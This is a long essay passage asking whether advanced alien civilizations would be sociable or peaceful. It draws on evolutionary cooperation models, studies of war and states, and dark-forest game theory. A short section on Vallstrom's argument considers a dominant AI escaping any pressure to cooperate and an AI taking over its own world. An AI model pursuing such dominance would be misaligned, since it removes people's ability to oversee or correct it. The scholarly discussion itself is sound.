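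Unrelated animals can gain by taking turns to help. The biologist Robert Trivers called this reciprocal altruism in 1971. As Stevens and Duque (2016) explain, each helper recovers the immediate cost over repeated meetings. The game in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* gives a simple example. In each round, both players can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Suppose that your partner plays tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying whatever you did last. After each round, there is a probability w that you will meet again. If you always help, you can expect (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. If you never help, you get b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is better if

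wb > c.

If help gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the helper, the chance of meeting again must be more than one in three for cooperation to last. This is Hamilton's formula with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. In a 1981 paper excerpted in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Robert Axelrod and Hamilton note that this chance depends on how long the individuals live and how much they move around. If both know which meeting will be their last, neither has a reason to help in it, so neither has a reason to help in the one before, and so on back to the first.

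Reciprocity may explain less of the cooperation in nature than this result suggests. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, firm evidence of reciprocity in animals is rare, and coercion and mutual benefit may be more important. In one experiment, pairs of blue jays learned to cooperate when cooperating was better for each bird whatever the other did, but not when each could gain by cheating. An observer who saw only the cooperating birds might wrongly infer that they were willing to return favours.

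Neither mechanism produces general kindness. Raybeck quotes two primatologists who think that monkeys and apes usually cooperate to outcompete rivals for personal gain. Cooperation within a group can even grow alongside hostility to outsiders.

### *Darwin's Aliens*

*Darwin's Aliens* (2017), by the biologists Levin, Scott, Cooper and West, examines what natural selection implies about life on other planets. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their differences, and reproduce more or less successfully because of them. It is the only process we know of that can produce the appearance of design without a designer. The paper therefore argues that any alien more elaborate than a simple replicating molecule must be a product of natural selection, or of a designer that natural selection produced.

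They then consider complex aliens, which have many specialized parts that work together. On Earth, such complexity has come largely from what biologists call major transitions, in which individuals that used to reproduce independently become able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, and conflict among them almost disappears. Genes joined to form genomes, two kinds of simple cell merged to form the complex cell, cells formed many-celled bodies, and some insects formed colonies with specialized workers.

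Selection normally favours parts that reproduce at one another's expense, so something must align their interests. In a human body, every cell descends from one fertilized egg. A hand cell therefore has the same genes as a sperm or egg cell and can pass on all of them by helping it. A termite colony can start with one pair that mate only with each other, so a worker's siblings carry as many of her genes, on average, as her own offspring would. She passes on more genes by helping her parents if the colony can raise more young that way. If her mother had many mates, most of her siblings would be half-siblings, and to pass on more genes she would have to help raise more than two of them for each offspring she gave up.

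Unrelated partners can also come to share an interest if neither can reproduce without the other. This is how mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, became part of the cell. When the parts' interests are less closely aligned, cheats spread. Slime moulds whose cells are not all clones cooperate to some extent, but they have never evolved complex bodies.

Levin and his colleagues therefore predict that complex aliens will consist of smaller units nested inside larger ones, with something that removes conflict at each level, probably a bottleneck like the fertilized egg. They also imagine a "society of societies", in which whole colonies specialize and depend on one another completely.

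The prediction depends on the alien having evolved, being complex in their sense, and having become complex when separate units joined together. They concede that a single replicator that grew its own limbs and organs would prove them wrong. They do not claim that life elsewhere must become complex.

Even if they are right, the cooperation they predict is among an organism's parts. A tiger's ancestors went through the transitions that produced genomes, complex cells and many-celled bodies, yet an adult tiger lives mostly alone. We could be confident that an unknown organism's cells cooperated and still not know whether it was sociable.

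### Octopuses, colonies and single minds

Octopuses show that intelligence does not require a social life. Their line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, so they evolved their intelligence independently. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes their thinking as flexible in many kinds of situation, although they are largely solitary. They usually die after breeding once and give their young little or no care after hatching, whereas Raybeck expected intelligent animals to have long childhoods, which would draw them into groups to protect and teach their young.

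*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. After allowing for body size and ancestry, it found larger brains in species that live on or near the seafloor, where food is generally richer and more varied than in open water. This association was about two-thirds as strong as the one between brain size and body size. Species that live in groups had slightly smaller brains on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The study cannot show that habitat caused the larger brains, but it gives no support to the idea that cephalopods had to be social to evolve intelligence.

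A typical octopus is not sociable. Cannibalism alone would make group life difficult, and Basava and colleagues found reports of it in 21 of the 79 species they studied. But octopuses are consistent with the argument from technology. They use simple tools, and most of what each octopus learns is lost when it dies, as we would expect of a solitary species if the argument is right.

Worker ants are sociable in that they live and work together. But Levin and his colleagues treat an ant colony as an individual, and a colony is sociable only if it cooperates with other colonies. Many colonies fight their neighbours to the death. The members of an unknown civilization could likewise be sociable while the civilization was not. Some of the harmony inside insect colonies also comes from coercion. Honeybee workers, for example, eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

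If all the members of a civilization joined their brains into one mind, its technology would be good evidence that its ancestors had been sociable, but it would have nobody left to be sociable with. It could still have the disposition. A castaway is no less sociable than before and may talk for hours to the crew of the first ship that arrives. But over a million years, a mind could lose a disposition it never used, as cave fish have lost their sight.

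Survival could be evidence for a single mind over a civilization with many members. In Sotos's formula, the risk of self-destruction grows with the number of parties able to cause it. If each party has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of causing total destruction, a single mind has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50,000 years, while a civilization of ten such parties has about a 0.7 per cent chance. Survival for that long would therefore favour the single mind by a factor of about 90. This assumes that the single mind makes fatal mistakes no more often than each of the ten parties would, although it has nobody to point out its mistakes.

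A designed agent need not have social ancestors. If its makers gave it all its technology, that technology would be evidence that they were sociable, but not that the agent is. They could have built it to enjoy company, to tolerate company or to work alone. Copies of the agent would not necessarily cooperate either, even if they all had the same desires. They could work together if they all wanted there to be more forests, but they would be rivals if each wanted the same forest for itself.

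### Cooperative pressure on evolving AIs

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) argues that AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things if they too varied, passed on their features, and succeeded or failed because of them. Vallstrom regards morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation. Cooperators often do better than loners, and they lose least by sharing when extra resources bring diminishing returns. He concludes that old societies and highly capable AIs would tend to become more cooperative as they grew richer and safer, and would have little reason to colonize whole galaxies.

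His main example is of foragers whose luck varies. We can illustrate this by assuming that each doubling of a forager's food is worth one point. One day a forager brings home 16 units of food, worth 4 points, and her neighbour brings home 1 unit, worth 0 points. If they share equally, each has 8.5 units, worth about 3.1 points. The lucky forager loses 0.9 points and her neighbour gains 3.1. If their luck alternates, each averages 3.1 points with sharing and 2 points without it.

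But diminishing returns also reduce the value of being repaid. An agent that always has 1,000 units would lose only about 0.011 points by giving away the same 7.5 units, and would gain about as much when repaid. It gains nothing from the exchange even if its partner is certain to repay. The foragers benefit because either might go hungry. An agent with secure supplies would lose little by being generous, but it would need a motive other than repayment.

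Vallstrom's evidence that wealth makes people more cooperative is also mixed. In one study, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But in some experiments, people offered others a smaller share as the sum grew, and were less reluctant to lie when they had more to gain.

An agent strong enough to take what it wants might face no pressure to cooperate, because nobody could punish it or withhold anything it needed. It might also not be subject to selection, since a single agent with no rivals or offspring is not part of an evolving population. Vallstrom's argument applies only to AIs that meet the conditions for evolution, and a dominant AI could prevent others from meeting those conditions.

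*Alien Axiology*, an online essay, replies that in an infinite universe there is always someone more intelligent, so a species that dominates weaker ones invites a stronger species to do the same to it. The essay applies this argument to an AI that takes over its own world, since it might later meet many others. This is a reason for caution if a stronger party is likely to arrive, learn how the agent has behaved, and treat it accordingly. But a stronger party might never come. The essay also assumes that such a party would have a reason to be fair, when it could simply take what it wanted, even from an agent that had been gentle.

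Vallstrom also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to explain why we see no other civilizations. Avoiding it requires cooperation, and he expects evolution to favour societies that solve problems of cooperation. But a society that fails to avoid nuclear war may not get a second chance. And if he is right that most societies avoid it, then most technological civilizations will survive this danger whatever else they are like, and we could learn little more about any one of them from its survival.

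### Strangers at interstellar distances

A species could be highly sociable at home and still have no reason to help anyone in another planetary system. As Keith Cooper pointed out, aliens are presumably not related to us, so kin selection cannot favour their helping us at any loss to themselves, however much we would gain. Kin selection might favour helping a civilization's own colonies, but relatedness declines quickly there. Second cousins have a relatedness of only 1/32, so kin selection favours helping one only if the recipient gains more than 32 times what the helper loses.

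Reciprocity does not need common ancestry, but Cooper also noted that replies would be slow. Suppose two civilizations are 1,000 light-years apart, about a hundredth of the width of the Galaxy. If one sends useful information and the other replies at once, the sender waits 2,000 years. If each has a 1 per cent risk of destruction per century, the chance that the other survives to reply and the sender survives to receive the reply is about 74 per cent. So civilizations that have proved very durable might have a good chance of completing an exchange.

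They would also have to be extremely patient. If the sender discounts the future by 0.1 per cent a year, the reply must be worth about ten times as much as the resources used to send the original message. At 1 per cent a year, it must be worth about 600 million times as much. The delay also protects cheats, because a civilization that takes the information and sends nothing back would not lose its partner's help for many centuries. Sending goods would be even slower. Vallstrom cites research suggesting that lasers could accelerate spacecraft weighing a couple of grams to a tenth of the speed of light, but even then the trip would take 10,000 years.

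If distant civilizations exchange anything, it will probably be information, as Lane argued. Vallstrom suggests that old societies and AIs could form groups that share what they learn, so that none has to repeat another's explorations. Such a group would have less reason to include newcomers who could teach it nothing new. He expects that old societies would gain almost nothing by contacting us, though they might help another old society that asked, if this required little of them.

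## From peace at home to peace with outsiders

Even a civilization that has no reason to help strangers might have learned not to harm them. The best statement of the idea that peace at home leads to peace abroad is in Lemarchand's *Counting on Beauty* (2008), which asks whether individuals who have learned to live together peacefully might not extend the same benevolence to other planets. As in his earlier essay, Lemarchand thinks that their own survival would have taught them to respect others and leave younger species alone. He thinks they might help younger species develop in their own way, but would tell them very little about science and technology, for fear of giving them new ways to destroy themselves.

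Lemarchand poses the step from peace at home to peace with outsiders as a question, and other writers on SETI disagree about the answer. Tough, in *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?*, thinks advanced species probably want to help younger ones quite a lot. *Null or Negative Effects of ETI Contact in the Next Millennium* argues that it is just as reasonable to expect advanced life to control other life whenever it can.

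### What the step requires

Lemarchand's explanation works only if the civilization's restraint at home comes from a general moral attitude rather than from fear, policing or habit, if that attitude covers outsiders, and if the civilization still has it when it meets them. If we gave each of these conditions a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all three would be about 34 per cent. The chance that the civilization is harmless could be higher, since it might also leave outsiders alone because it is too far away or not interested.

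There is some evidence that societies that are peaceful at home also tend to be more peaceful towards outsiders. Ember and Ember (2004), in *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, review studies of up to 186 mostly pre-industrial societies. Of those that no outside power had forced to stop fighting, more than 70 per cent had war every year, in every fighting season or constantly. Societies with more war among their own communities generally also had more war with other peoples, and those with more war of any kind had more homicide and assault. So if we knew only that a human society was peaceful at home, we would have some reason to expect it to be more peaceful than average towards its neighbours.

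But Ember and Ember think that war leads to violence at home more than the reverse. Parents who expect war raise their sons to be aggressive warriors, and the sons then also hurt people in their own community. Parents encouraged aggression less in societies that an outside power had pacified, and least where peace had come earliest. This suggests that aggression learned for war spreads to life at home. Lemarchand's argument depends on a different process, in which restraint learned at home extends to outsiders.

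Internal and external war may also have a common cause. The best predictor of frequent war was the threat of natural disasters that destroy food supplies unpredictably, followed by parents teaching children to mistrust others. Together they accounted for half of the variation in how often societies fought. Regular shortages, such as a hungry season every year, did not predict war. The winners almost always took land or other resources, even when they were not short of any. Ember and Ember interpret this as insurance against future disasters. An old civilization might have supplies so secure that it did not need such insurance, or it might plan so far ahead that it worried about disasters most people would ignore.

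The closest parallel to Lemarchand's idea is a finding that communities of the same people fought each other less where most adults took part in decisions, where they could remove leaders peacefully, and where the losers of a dispute stayed in the community. Ember and Ember suggest that people who are used to settling disagreements this way also do so with other groups, but only if both sides are relatively democratic. A civilization might therefore be peaceful only towards strangers whose politics it recognized. Ember and Ember also warn that a society with no violence at all would probably be very coercive, so we could learn little about its members' attitudes from its peacefulness.

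Moral concern does sometimes spread to new groups. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, also helped found Britain's first society for preventing cruelty to animals. But it often excludes outsiders. The citizens of democratic Athens settled their own disputes by debate and vote, yet in 416 BC they killed the men of the island of Melos and enslaved the women and children. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) quotes Jared Diamond, who points out that humans have killed, infected, displaced and dissected both unfamiliar humans and other intelligent apes. He thinks extraterrestrials might treat us the same way.

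Large, well-organized societies have not reliably learned to spare their enemies either. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* tests this relationship in a worldwide sample of societies. As the title indicates, there was no strong tendency for armies with formal discipline to distinguish soldiers from civilians better than raiding parties do, or to kill more people because they fight on a larger scale.

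Even genuine concern for outsiders might not last. Fog (2017), in *Warlike and Peaceful Societies*, argues that humans have evolved to adapt to either war or peace, becoming authoritarian and belligerent when their group is in danger and tolerant when it is secure. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years*, a study of the central Andes, found that the same regions alternated between peace and violence as local conditions changed. A stable climate mattered more for peace than a good one. Michaud and Cooper (2011), in *SETI*, a dialogue about contact, likewise conclude from human history that whether civilizations act peacefully or with hostility depends on their circumstances, not their nature.

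If aliens resemble humans in this respect, a civilization's million years of peace might be evidence that it was secure throughout that time. The arrival of strangers could end that security, so its past conduct might be a poor guide to how it would treat them.

### Parochial altruism

Kindness within a group may even have evolved together with hostility to outsiders. Altruists help other members of their group to their own disadvantage. Parochial people are hostile to other groups, and so lose whatever they could gain from friendly dealings with them. Natural selection should therefore remove both traits. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) used simulations to show that the two traits can survive together, although neither would survive alone.

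Their simulated agents have two genes. One makes an agent either tolerant or parochial, and the other makes it either altruistic or not, so there are four types of agent. Children inherit their parents' traits, with occasional mutations, according to a review that Bownds (2007) quotes on his blog.

| Type | Towards its own group | Towards other groups | In war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant, not altruistic | Does not help | Friendly | Does not fight |
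| Tolerant altruist | Helps at its own cost | Friendly | Does not fight |
| Parochial, not altruistic | Does not help | Hostile | Lets others fight |
| Parochial altruist | Helps at its own cost | Hostile | Fights |

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, give the rules. There are 20 groups of 26 agents. All of them start out tolerant and not altruistic, so the other types can appear only by mutation. If a fraction t₁ of one group and t₂ of another are tolerant, the chance that a meeting between the two groups is hostile is

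1 − t₁t₂.

If everyone in one group is parochial, the meeting is certain to be hostile, however tolerant the other group is.

A hostile meeting does not always lead to war. Let d be the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. The chance of war is d, and the group with the larger share then wins with a probability of

½ + ½d.

Suppose one group is 60 per cent parochial altruists and 40 per cent tolerant members, and a second group is 20 per cent parochial altruists and 80 per cent tolerant members. A meeting between them has a 68 per cent chance of being hostile, and a hostile meeting has a 40 per cent chance of leading to war, so about 27 per cent of their meetings lead to war. The first group wins 70 per cent of these wars, and the rest are draws.

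Parochial altruists on both sides risk death in a war, which should make them rarer. But as Dienekes (2007) explains, the winners' offspring then replenish the losing group. Fighting can therefore spread the fighters' genes even though many fighters die.

Bowles, in an article quoted by Bownds (2008), writes that after thousands of generations the simulated populations tend to end up in one of two states. In one, most agents are tolerant and selfish, and there is little war. In the other, most are parochial and altruistic, and wars are frequent and deadly. Populations occasionally switch from one state to the other. So the agents that treat their own group best are the most dangerous to outsiders, which is nearly the opposite of what Lemarchand expects.

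Under these rules, two groups with equal shares of parochial altruists never go to war, however much they hate each other, because d is zero. They start fighting only when one becomes stronger than the other. Even a long peace between equals would therefore be weak evidence of how either would treat weaker strangers, who might include us.

The model shows that altruism and hostility can evolve together, not that they did so in humans. Choi and Bowles built in the rules that connect parochialism to war and altruism to victory. They think prehistoric war was deadly enough for the process to work, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's *With Love Comes War* reports that early conflicts may have caused a share of all deaths up to ten times that caused by Europe's twentieth-century wars. Archaeologists disagree about how common such wars were. The model also leaves out violence within groups,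 so we cannot tell whether its generous altruists would have avoided a civil war.

The process also requires wars to leave a winner. If parochial altruists fought with weapons that destroyed everyone, no children would be left to replace the losers. A hostile group could still survive the invention of such weapons without becoming more tolerant if it had already conquered all the others, because it would have no outsiders left to fight. The argument from survival therefore can't assume that these weapons would eliminate hostile groups. The surviving group's hostility might fade with disuse, but nothing in the model requires that.

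### War and the growth of states

The complexity scientist Peter Turchin makes a similar argument about whole societies in *Aliens*. He accepts that a person's chance of being killed by another human has fallen at least tenfold over the past few thousand years. He thinks this happened mainly because people learned to cooperate in larger and larger groups, which suppressed violence within the groups while wars between them became bigger.

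These trends are compatible. Suppose that 1,000 villages of 500 people each lose five people a year in raids. Conquest then merges them into two kingdoms, which fight one war every ten years that kills 5,000 people. The death rate falls from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent, although each war kills a thousand times as many people as a village used to lose in a year. People are safer even though neither kingdom has become kinder to outsiders.

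Turchin also thinks that competition between societies created the cooperation. *Of Course War Is Evil* presents this as his explanation of how people came to live in huge, complex and peaceful societies. He and three colleagues had tested the idea in 2013 with a simulation, in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies*. They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres across. Each farming square began as an independent community, and neighbouring communities could attack each other.

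The communities could acquire burdensome institutions that help large groups hold together. In the simulation, they lose these institutions more easily than they gain them, so the institutions remain rare unless something favours them. War favours them because larger societies with more of these institutions win more often, and the losers may have to adopt the winners' institutions. Military technology makes this forced adoption more likely. The technology begins on the Eurasian steppe, where people first fought with chariots and cavalry, and spreads outwards. Mountains help defenders. Large states tend to break up, but those with more of the institutions hold together better.

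Turchin and his colleagues compared the simulation's results with where and when large states existed between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, but only 16 per cent when they left out the spread of military technology. In a later study, published in 2020, Turchin and others found that large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was nearer, but not where the land was naturally more productive.

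This is a good fit for such a simple model, but to the locations of large states, not to records of wars. The 2020 study used distance from the steppe as a proxy for the intensity of war, and other things may also have spread from the steppe. If the theory is right, a large society can owe its internal peace to thousands of years of practice at defeating outsiders, so its survival would give us no reason to expect it to be gentle with new ones. The theory also raises doubt about how long such peace would last after a planet had united, since the wars that favoured the burdensome institutions would be over.

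Turchin also expects aliens to have few qualms about exterminating us if they evolved under pressures like ours. Most people are reluctant to kill other humans, but they commit atrocities more readily against enemies from a very different culture, whom they can persuade themselves are not really human. Aliens would not need to persuade themselves, since we are not members of their species. When one of his readers suggested that we have nothing aliens would want, Turchin answered that Earth might be excellent real estate for any life with similar needs. The reader replied that such aliens would find it easier to settle one of the many habitable planets without a technological species.

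### Whether belligerent societies die sooner

In both of these models, aggressive groups do well at the expense of others. The psychologist Albert Harrison argues that they do badly over longer periods, and that most advanced civilizations will therefore be peaceful. He addresses the question in his paper *The Relative Stability of Belligerent and Peaceful Societies* (2000) and in *Networking with Our Galactic Neighbors*. He thinks belligerent societies probably don't last long enough to make contact with others, and that if they do, their foreign policies may destroy them.

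In an essay on the long-term effects of contact, Harrison and Dick sort his evidence into three kinds. Democracies, which prefer to negotiate, have been replacing autocracies. Wars between nations have become rarer and less intense. And in mathematical models, countries that avoid aggression and join defensive pacts last longer than aggressive ones.

The evidence about democracies and the decline of war covers how nations have behaved recently. It doesn't show how long peaceful and warlike nations last. Harrison and Dick themselves ask whether it reflects a real trend or a random fluctuation that seems important because we are living through it. Harrison cites the military historian John Keegan, who suggested in the 1990s that war as we know it was about to disappear after some 5,000 years. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is one reason to doubt this.

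The models are more relevant. Harrison relies mainly on simulations that Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll published in 1994, in which states that started no wars but joined defensive alliances outlasted opportunistic and belligerent ones. He regards such simulations as free from the accidents of world history, but their results depend on the rules the researchers chose. The successful states were also not pacifists, since a member of a defensive alliance must be willing to fight for its allies.

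They also fail for a different reason from the one in the argument from survival. Harrison's example is Iraq, which seized Kuwait in 1990 and lost it because a coalition of its neighbours and their allies drove it out, not because it destroyed itself. A civilization that has united its planet has no such neighbours. It would face a coalition only if enough other civilizations were close enough to act together. Harrison thinks there may be such a coalition, a "Galactic Club" of communicating civilizations. But a defensive alliance protects its members, and humans have not joined one.

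Harrison adds that advanced civilizations will have fewer reasons to fight because space offers almost limitless resources. He cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that hostility over territory became dangerous only as Earth filled up, and would become harmless again once people could spread into space. Harrison and Dick report Dyson's calculation that growth of 2 per cent a year for a thousand years would multiply the human population by 500 million and still leave ample room for more. But von Hoerner's arithmetic suggests that the room would not last long unless growth slowed.

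Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, doubts that competition between states is strict enough to eliminate reckless ones. The idea that it is came into the study of international relations from evolutionary economics, which also produced the argument about profit-maximizing firms. Rendall argues that states can survive with many different policies. If so, we can infer as little about a state's conduct from its age as we can about a firm's.

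Studies of real states differ on how the risk of ending changes with age. Samuel Arbesman, in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), analysed 41 ancient empires, which lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans fitted a constant risk of ending, so an old empire was no safer than a young one. Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states in *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023) and found that the risk rose for about the first two centuries of a state's life and then levelled off.

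Neither study compared warlike states with peaceful ones, so neither tests Harrison's claim directly. But large and lasting differences between states should have made the average hazard fall as the states aged. Suppose half of all empires were belligerent and lasted 110 years on average, while the others were peaceful and lasted 330. The belligerent ones would disappear faster, so the average hazard among those remaining would fall from about 0.61 per cent a year at the start to 0.44 per cent after 200 years. The average hazard falls for the same reason among Vaupel and Yashin's released prisoners.

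Arbesman's sample is too small to rule this out, because only about 15 of 41 such empires would still exist after 200 years. Scheffer's much larger sample shows a rise in the risk of collapse over the same period. If warlike states did die sooner, something else must have outweighed the effect. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may have grown more fragile with age because of environmental damage, growing inequality or institutions that enriched a few people at the expense of the rest.

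We could learn little about civilizations with world-ending weapons even from a clear difference between warlike and peaceful states. When a premodern state ended, most of its people usually lived on under other rulers. A reckless king could lose his kingdom but not end the human species, and winning might make his state larger and safer. Nuclear weapons change what an aggressor risks, but only a few states have had them, none for more than 81 years. A large nuclear war could also destroy several of these states at once, so we can't treat them as independent cases and have only a single short trial of whether a planet can survive such weapons.

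### Harm from impartial values

Even if Lemarchand is right and a civilization's concern for others extends to everyone, we might not be safe from it. Baum and colleagues take the optimistic view seriously because they think uncooperative civilizations may well die sooner, but they distinguish two kinds of values a civilization might have. A selfish civilization values only its own lives, happiness or other goods for their own sake. A universalist one values such things equally wherever they occur and tries to produce as much of them as it can.

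People tend to associate universal concern with peace. Baum and colleagues think this is because humans are so similar. War makes nearly all humans less happy, so anyone who wants to maximize human happiness will usually try to prevent it. Extraterrestrials might be so different from us that the same reasoning would lead them to attack.

A civilization might value all lives equally and want there to be as many as possible. If it could use the resources that support eight billion humans to support 800 billion beings of another kind, it would conclude that replacing us would be a hundred times better than leaving us alone. It could reach this conclusion without favoring its own kind. If humans used resources more efficiently, it would have the same reason to give up its own planet to us.

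A civilization that valued civilizations for their own sake would normally want ours to survive, but it might see our rapid growth as a danger to others. Suppose it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that humans would spread through the Galaxy and destroy 20 other civilizations. On average, two civilizations would then be lost if it left us alone, but only one if it destroyed us. It might prefer to persuade us to change, but if it thought that was hopeless, it would have a reason to strike before we became harder to stop. Baum and colleagues point out that our emissions are already changing Earth's atmosphere in ways that a distant astronomer could detect. They do not estimate how likely such an attack is.

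They also note that some humans already reason this way. A few environmentalists who value ecosystems for their own sake have argued that it would be better if humanity were much smaller or did not exist. These environmentalists are human themselves, so their view is not hostility to outsiders.

Both examples assume that the civilization is trying to maximize something. An equally impartial civilization could believe that nobody may kill innocent strangers, whatever good might come of it, and that belief would protect us in both cases. But we could not infer this belief from the civilization's survival, because a rule against any act that might destroy its own world would have been enough to keep it alive.

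A civilization could also harm us without wanting to kill anyone. Turchin imagines aliens who consider all life sacred but find our treatment of the poor repugnant, and so redistribute the world's income by force. Harrison and Dick suggest that a perfect civilization might take pity on us and improve us, and so destroy what makes us distinctive. Lemarchand's benevolent civilizations might instead leave us alone even when we needed help. If they withheld dangerous knowledge for our own good, they might also withhold what we needed to cure a plague.

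In contrast, a selfish civilization might be no danger to us. Baum and colleagues argue that if it had learned to live within its own resources, it would have little need for ours, unless it was expanding as fast as those resources allowed. It could leave humans in peace for a million years without caring what happened to them.

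## Peace between strangers who could destroy each other

A selfish civilization might leave us in peace because it had no need of our resources, but it might still attack us out of fear. If civilizations can reach one another, an old one has avoided being destroyed by its neighbours as well as by itself, so its age could be evidence of how it treats them. But some writers think it would have had to hide and strike first to survive, while others think it would have had to hold back from attacking or find allies. Each view is right for some combination of weapons and distances, and we do not know which combination is real.

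### The dark forest

The most pessimistic view is named after Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares civilizations to armed hunters creeping through a forest at night. The argument has five premises, although the last is usually unstated.

1. Every civilization puts its own survival first.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe does not.
3. No civilization can be sure of another's intentions, or of what the other thinks about its own.
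4. A weak civilization may become a dangerous one before a message can get there and back.
5. A first strike usually destroys its target and brings little risk of punishment.
6. So a civilization should hide, and should destroy any other that it finds.

In the novel, a character derives the conclusion from survival and finite matter, with the help of suspicion and sudden technological growth. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that survival and finite matter alone are not enough. Civilizations that satisfy both can stay at peace if they can verify each other's intentions, if some outside power punishes attackers, if strikes nearly always fail, or if they deal with each other often.

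Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) defend the premise about suspicion in *A Game of Stars*. They doubt that we could translate an alien message, and they argue that without communication, first contact could become a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears the other will.

### A game of attacking or waiting

A simple game, adapted from one of Ou's, shows how much depends on whether strikes succeed (5). Two civilizations have found each other, and each can attack or wait. If both wait, neither gains or loses anything. A civilization that dies loses 100, and launching an attack costs 1. A first strike fails with probability f. If it succeeds, the target can do no more harm. If it fails, the target retaliates, which costs the attacker another R. A civilization that waits faces a probability p that the other will attack it later, and that attack also fails with probability f.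 The expected payoffs are

attack: −1 − fR

wait: −100p(1 − f).

Attacking pays if its expected loss is smaller, which is the case when

f < (100p − 1)/(100p + R).

The table gives this threshold, the chance of failure at which attacking stops paying.

| Chance that the other would attack later (p) | Retaliation costs 10 | Retaliation costs 50 | Retaliation costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
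| 10% | 45% | 15% | 8% |
| 50% | 82% | 49% | 33% |
| 90% | 89% | 64% | 47% |

If a civilization sees a 10 per cent chance of a later attack, and retaliation would be half as bad for it as extinction, it should attack only if its strike has more than an 85 per cent chance of success.

But p depends on how the other civilization reasons. Suppose that one civilization in ten attacks whatever it finds, and that retaliation means a loss of 50. If the rest all wait, p is 10 per cent, and waiting remains their best choice if strikes fail more than 15 per cent of the time. If the rest all attack, p is 100 per cent, and attacking remains their best choice unless strikes fail more than 66 per cent of the time. When the failure rate is between 15 and 66 per cent, either habit sustains itself. Two galaxies with the same weapons and values could therefore settle into peace or war depending on what their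 civilizations happened to expect of one another, so peace would not show that the survivors were kinder.

### Suspicion and hiding

In the novel, even a civilization that means no harm may be attacked by a fearful neighbour. This gives it a reason to attack first, and the neighbour, foreseeing this, becomes more afraid. In the simplest version, a 10 per cent risk of attack rises to 19 per cent, then 27, and eventually almost 100. Ou points out that this assumes civilizations' thresholds for attacking are evenly spread, so that a little more fear always leads a few more of them to attack.

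If they are all alike, the chain either never starts or reaches everyone at once. In the game, when retaliation causes a loss of 50 and strikes fail 30 per cent of the time, attacking is the better choice only if p is above about 23 per cent. A danger of 10 per cent is too small to make anyone attack out of fear, so it stays at 10 per cent. If strikes fail only 10 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the same danger makes everyone attack.

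The case for hiding is stronger because it doesn't depend on strikes succeeding often. Suppose that broadcasting raises the chance of discovery by 10 percentage points, and that discovery raises the risk of extinction by 5 points. Broadcasting then adds half a point of risk, a loss of 0.5 in the units of the game. Hiding is better if the civilization loses less than that by staying hidden, including any benefits of contact it gives up. Ou concludes that hiding is better whenever extinction is bad enough compared with those benefits. This seems right if the benefits are, say, trade or knowledge. But contact might also help a civilization survive. A warning that cut its risk of self-destruction by one percentage point would reduce its risk of extinction twice as much as broadcasting increased it.

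Ou also ran simulations, including one in which a hundred civilizations died and new ones copied the survivors' habits. When 10 per cent of civilizations were hostile and strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time, both broadcasting and striking nearly disappeared. Striking did badly because a civilization usually found others that had not found it, so its strikes mostly killed neighbours that were no threat and exposed it to others.

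In the other simulation, civilizations grow at different rates and calculate whether a strike is worthwhile. Those that were not inherently hostile struck 68 per cent of the civilizations they found that were at most a fifth their size, but only 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. They struck about as often when no civilization was hostile, but almost never when Ou made strikes require a hundred times the resources. If this is realistic, an old civilization could have lived peacefully beside its equals for a very long time and still be dangerous to a newcomer like us.

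Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, found even more war. In their simulation, selfish civilizations always fought, and even civilizations that preferred not to destroy others sometimes attacked a growing neighbour whose intentions were unclear. But Kuusela and Roy assumed that attacks arrive instantly and that a stronger attacker always destroys a weaker target. In the game, this makes f zero, so attacking is worthwhile whenever p is above 1 per cent. Moral reluctance works like a higher launch cost, so a civilization that minded killing enough to raise the cost from 1 to 20 would still attack once p reached 20 per cent.

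### Kent's quiet survivors

Adrian Kent wrote *Too Damned Quiet?* in 2005, three years before Liu's novel appeared, but did not release it until 2011. He supposes that life has evolved fairly often, that species from different planets have met fairly often, and that these meetings have often destroyed conspicuous species or made them inconspicuous. This selection would leave mostly species that are hard to notice.

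Unlike the dark forest argument, this explanation does not require any species to reason about strategy. Some species might hide deliberately, but others might lack the curiosity to announce themselves, and could outlast bolder species without ever learning that there was any danger. Others might be so strange that nobody recognizes them as alive, or might use resources that nobody else wants.

Kent raises a serious difficulty with his own argument. A predator that takes over a conspicuous planet may reveal itself to other predators. If that risk deters every predator, conspicuous species are safe. He therefore expects a mixture of strategies and claims only that selection may have made conspicuous species much rarer, which he admits is not obviously the most likely outcome.

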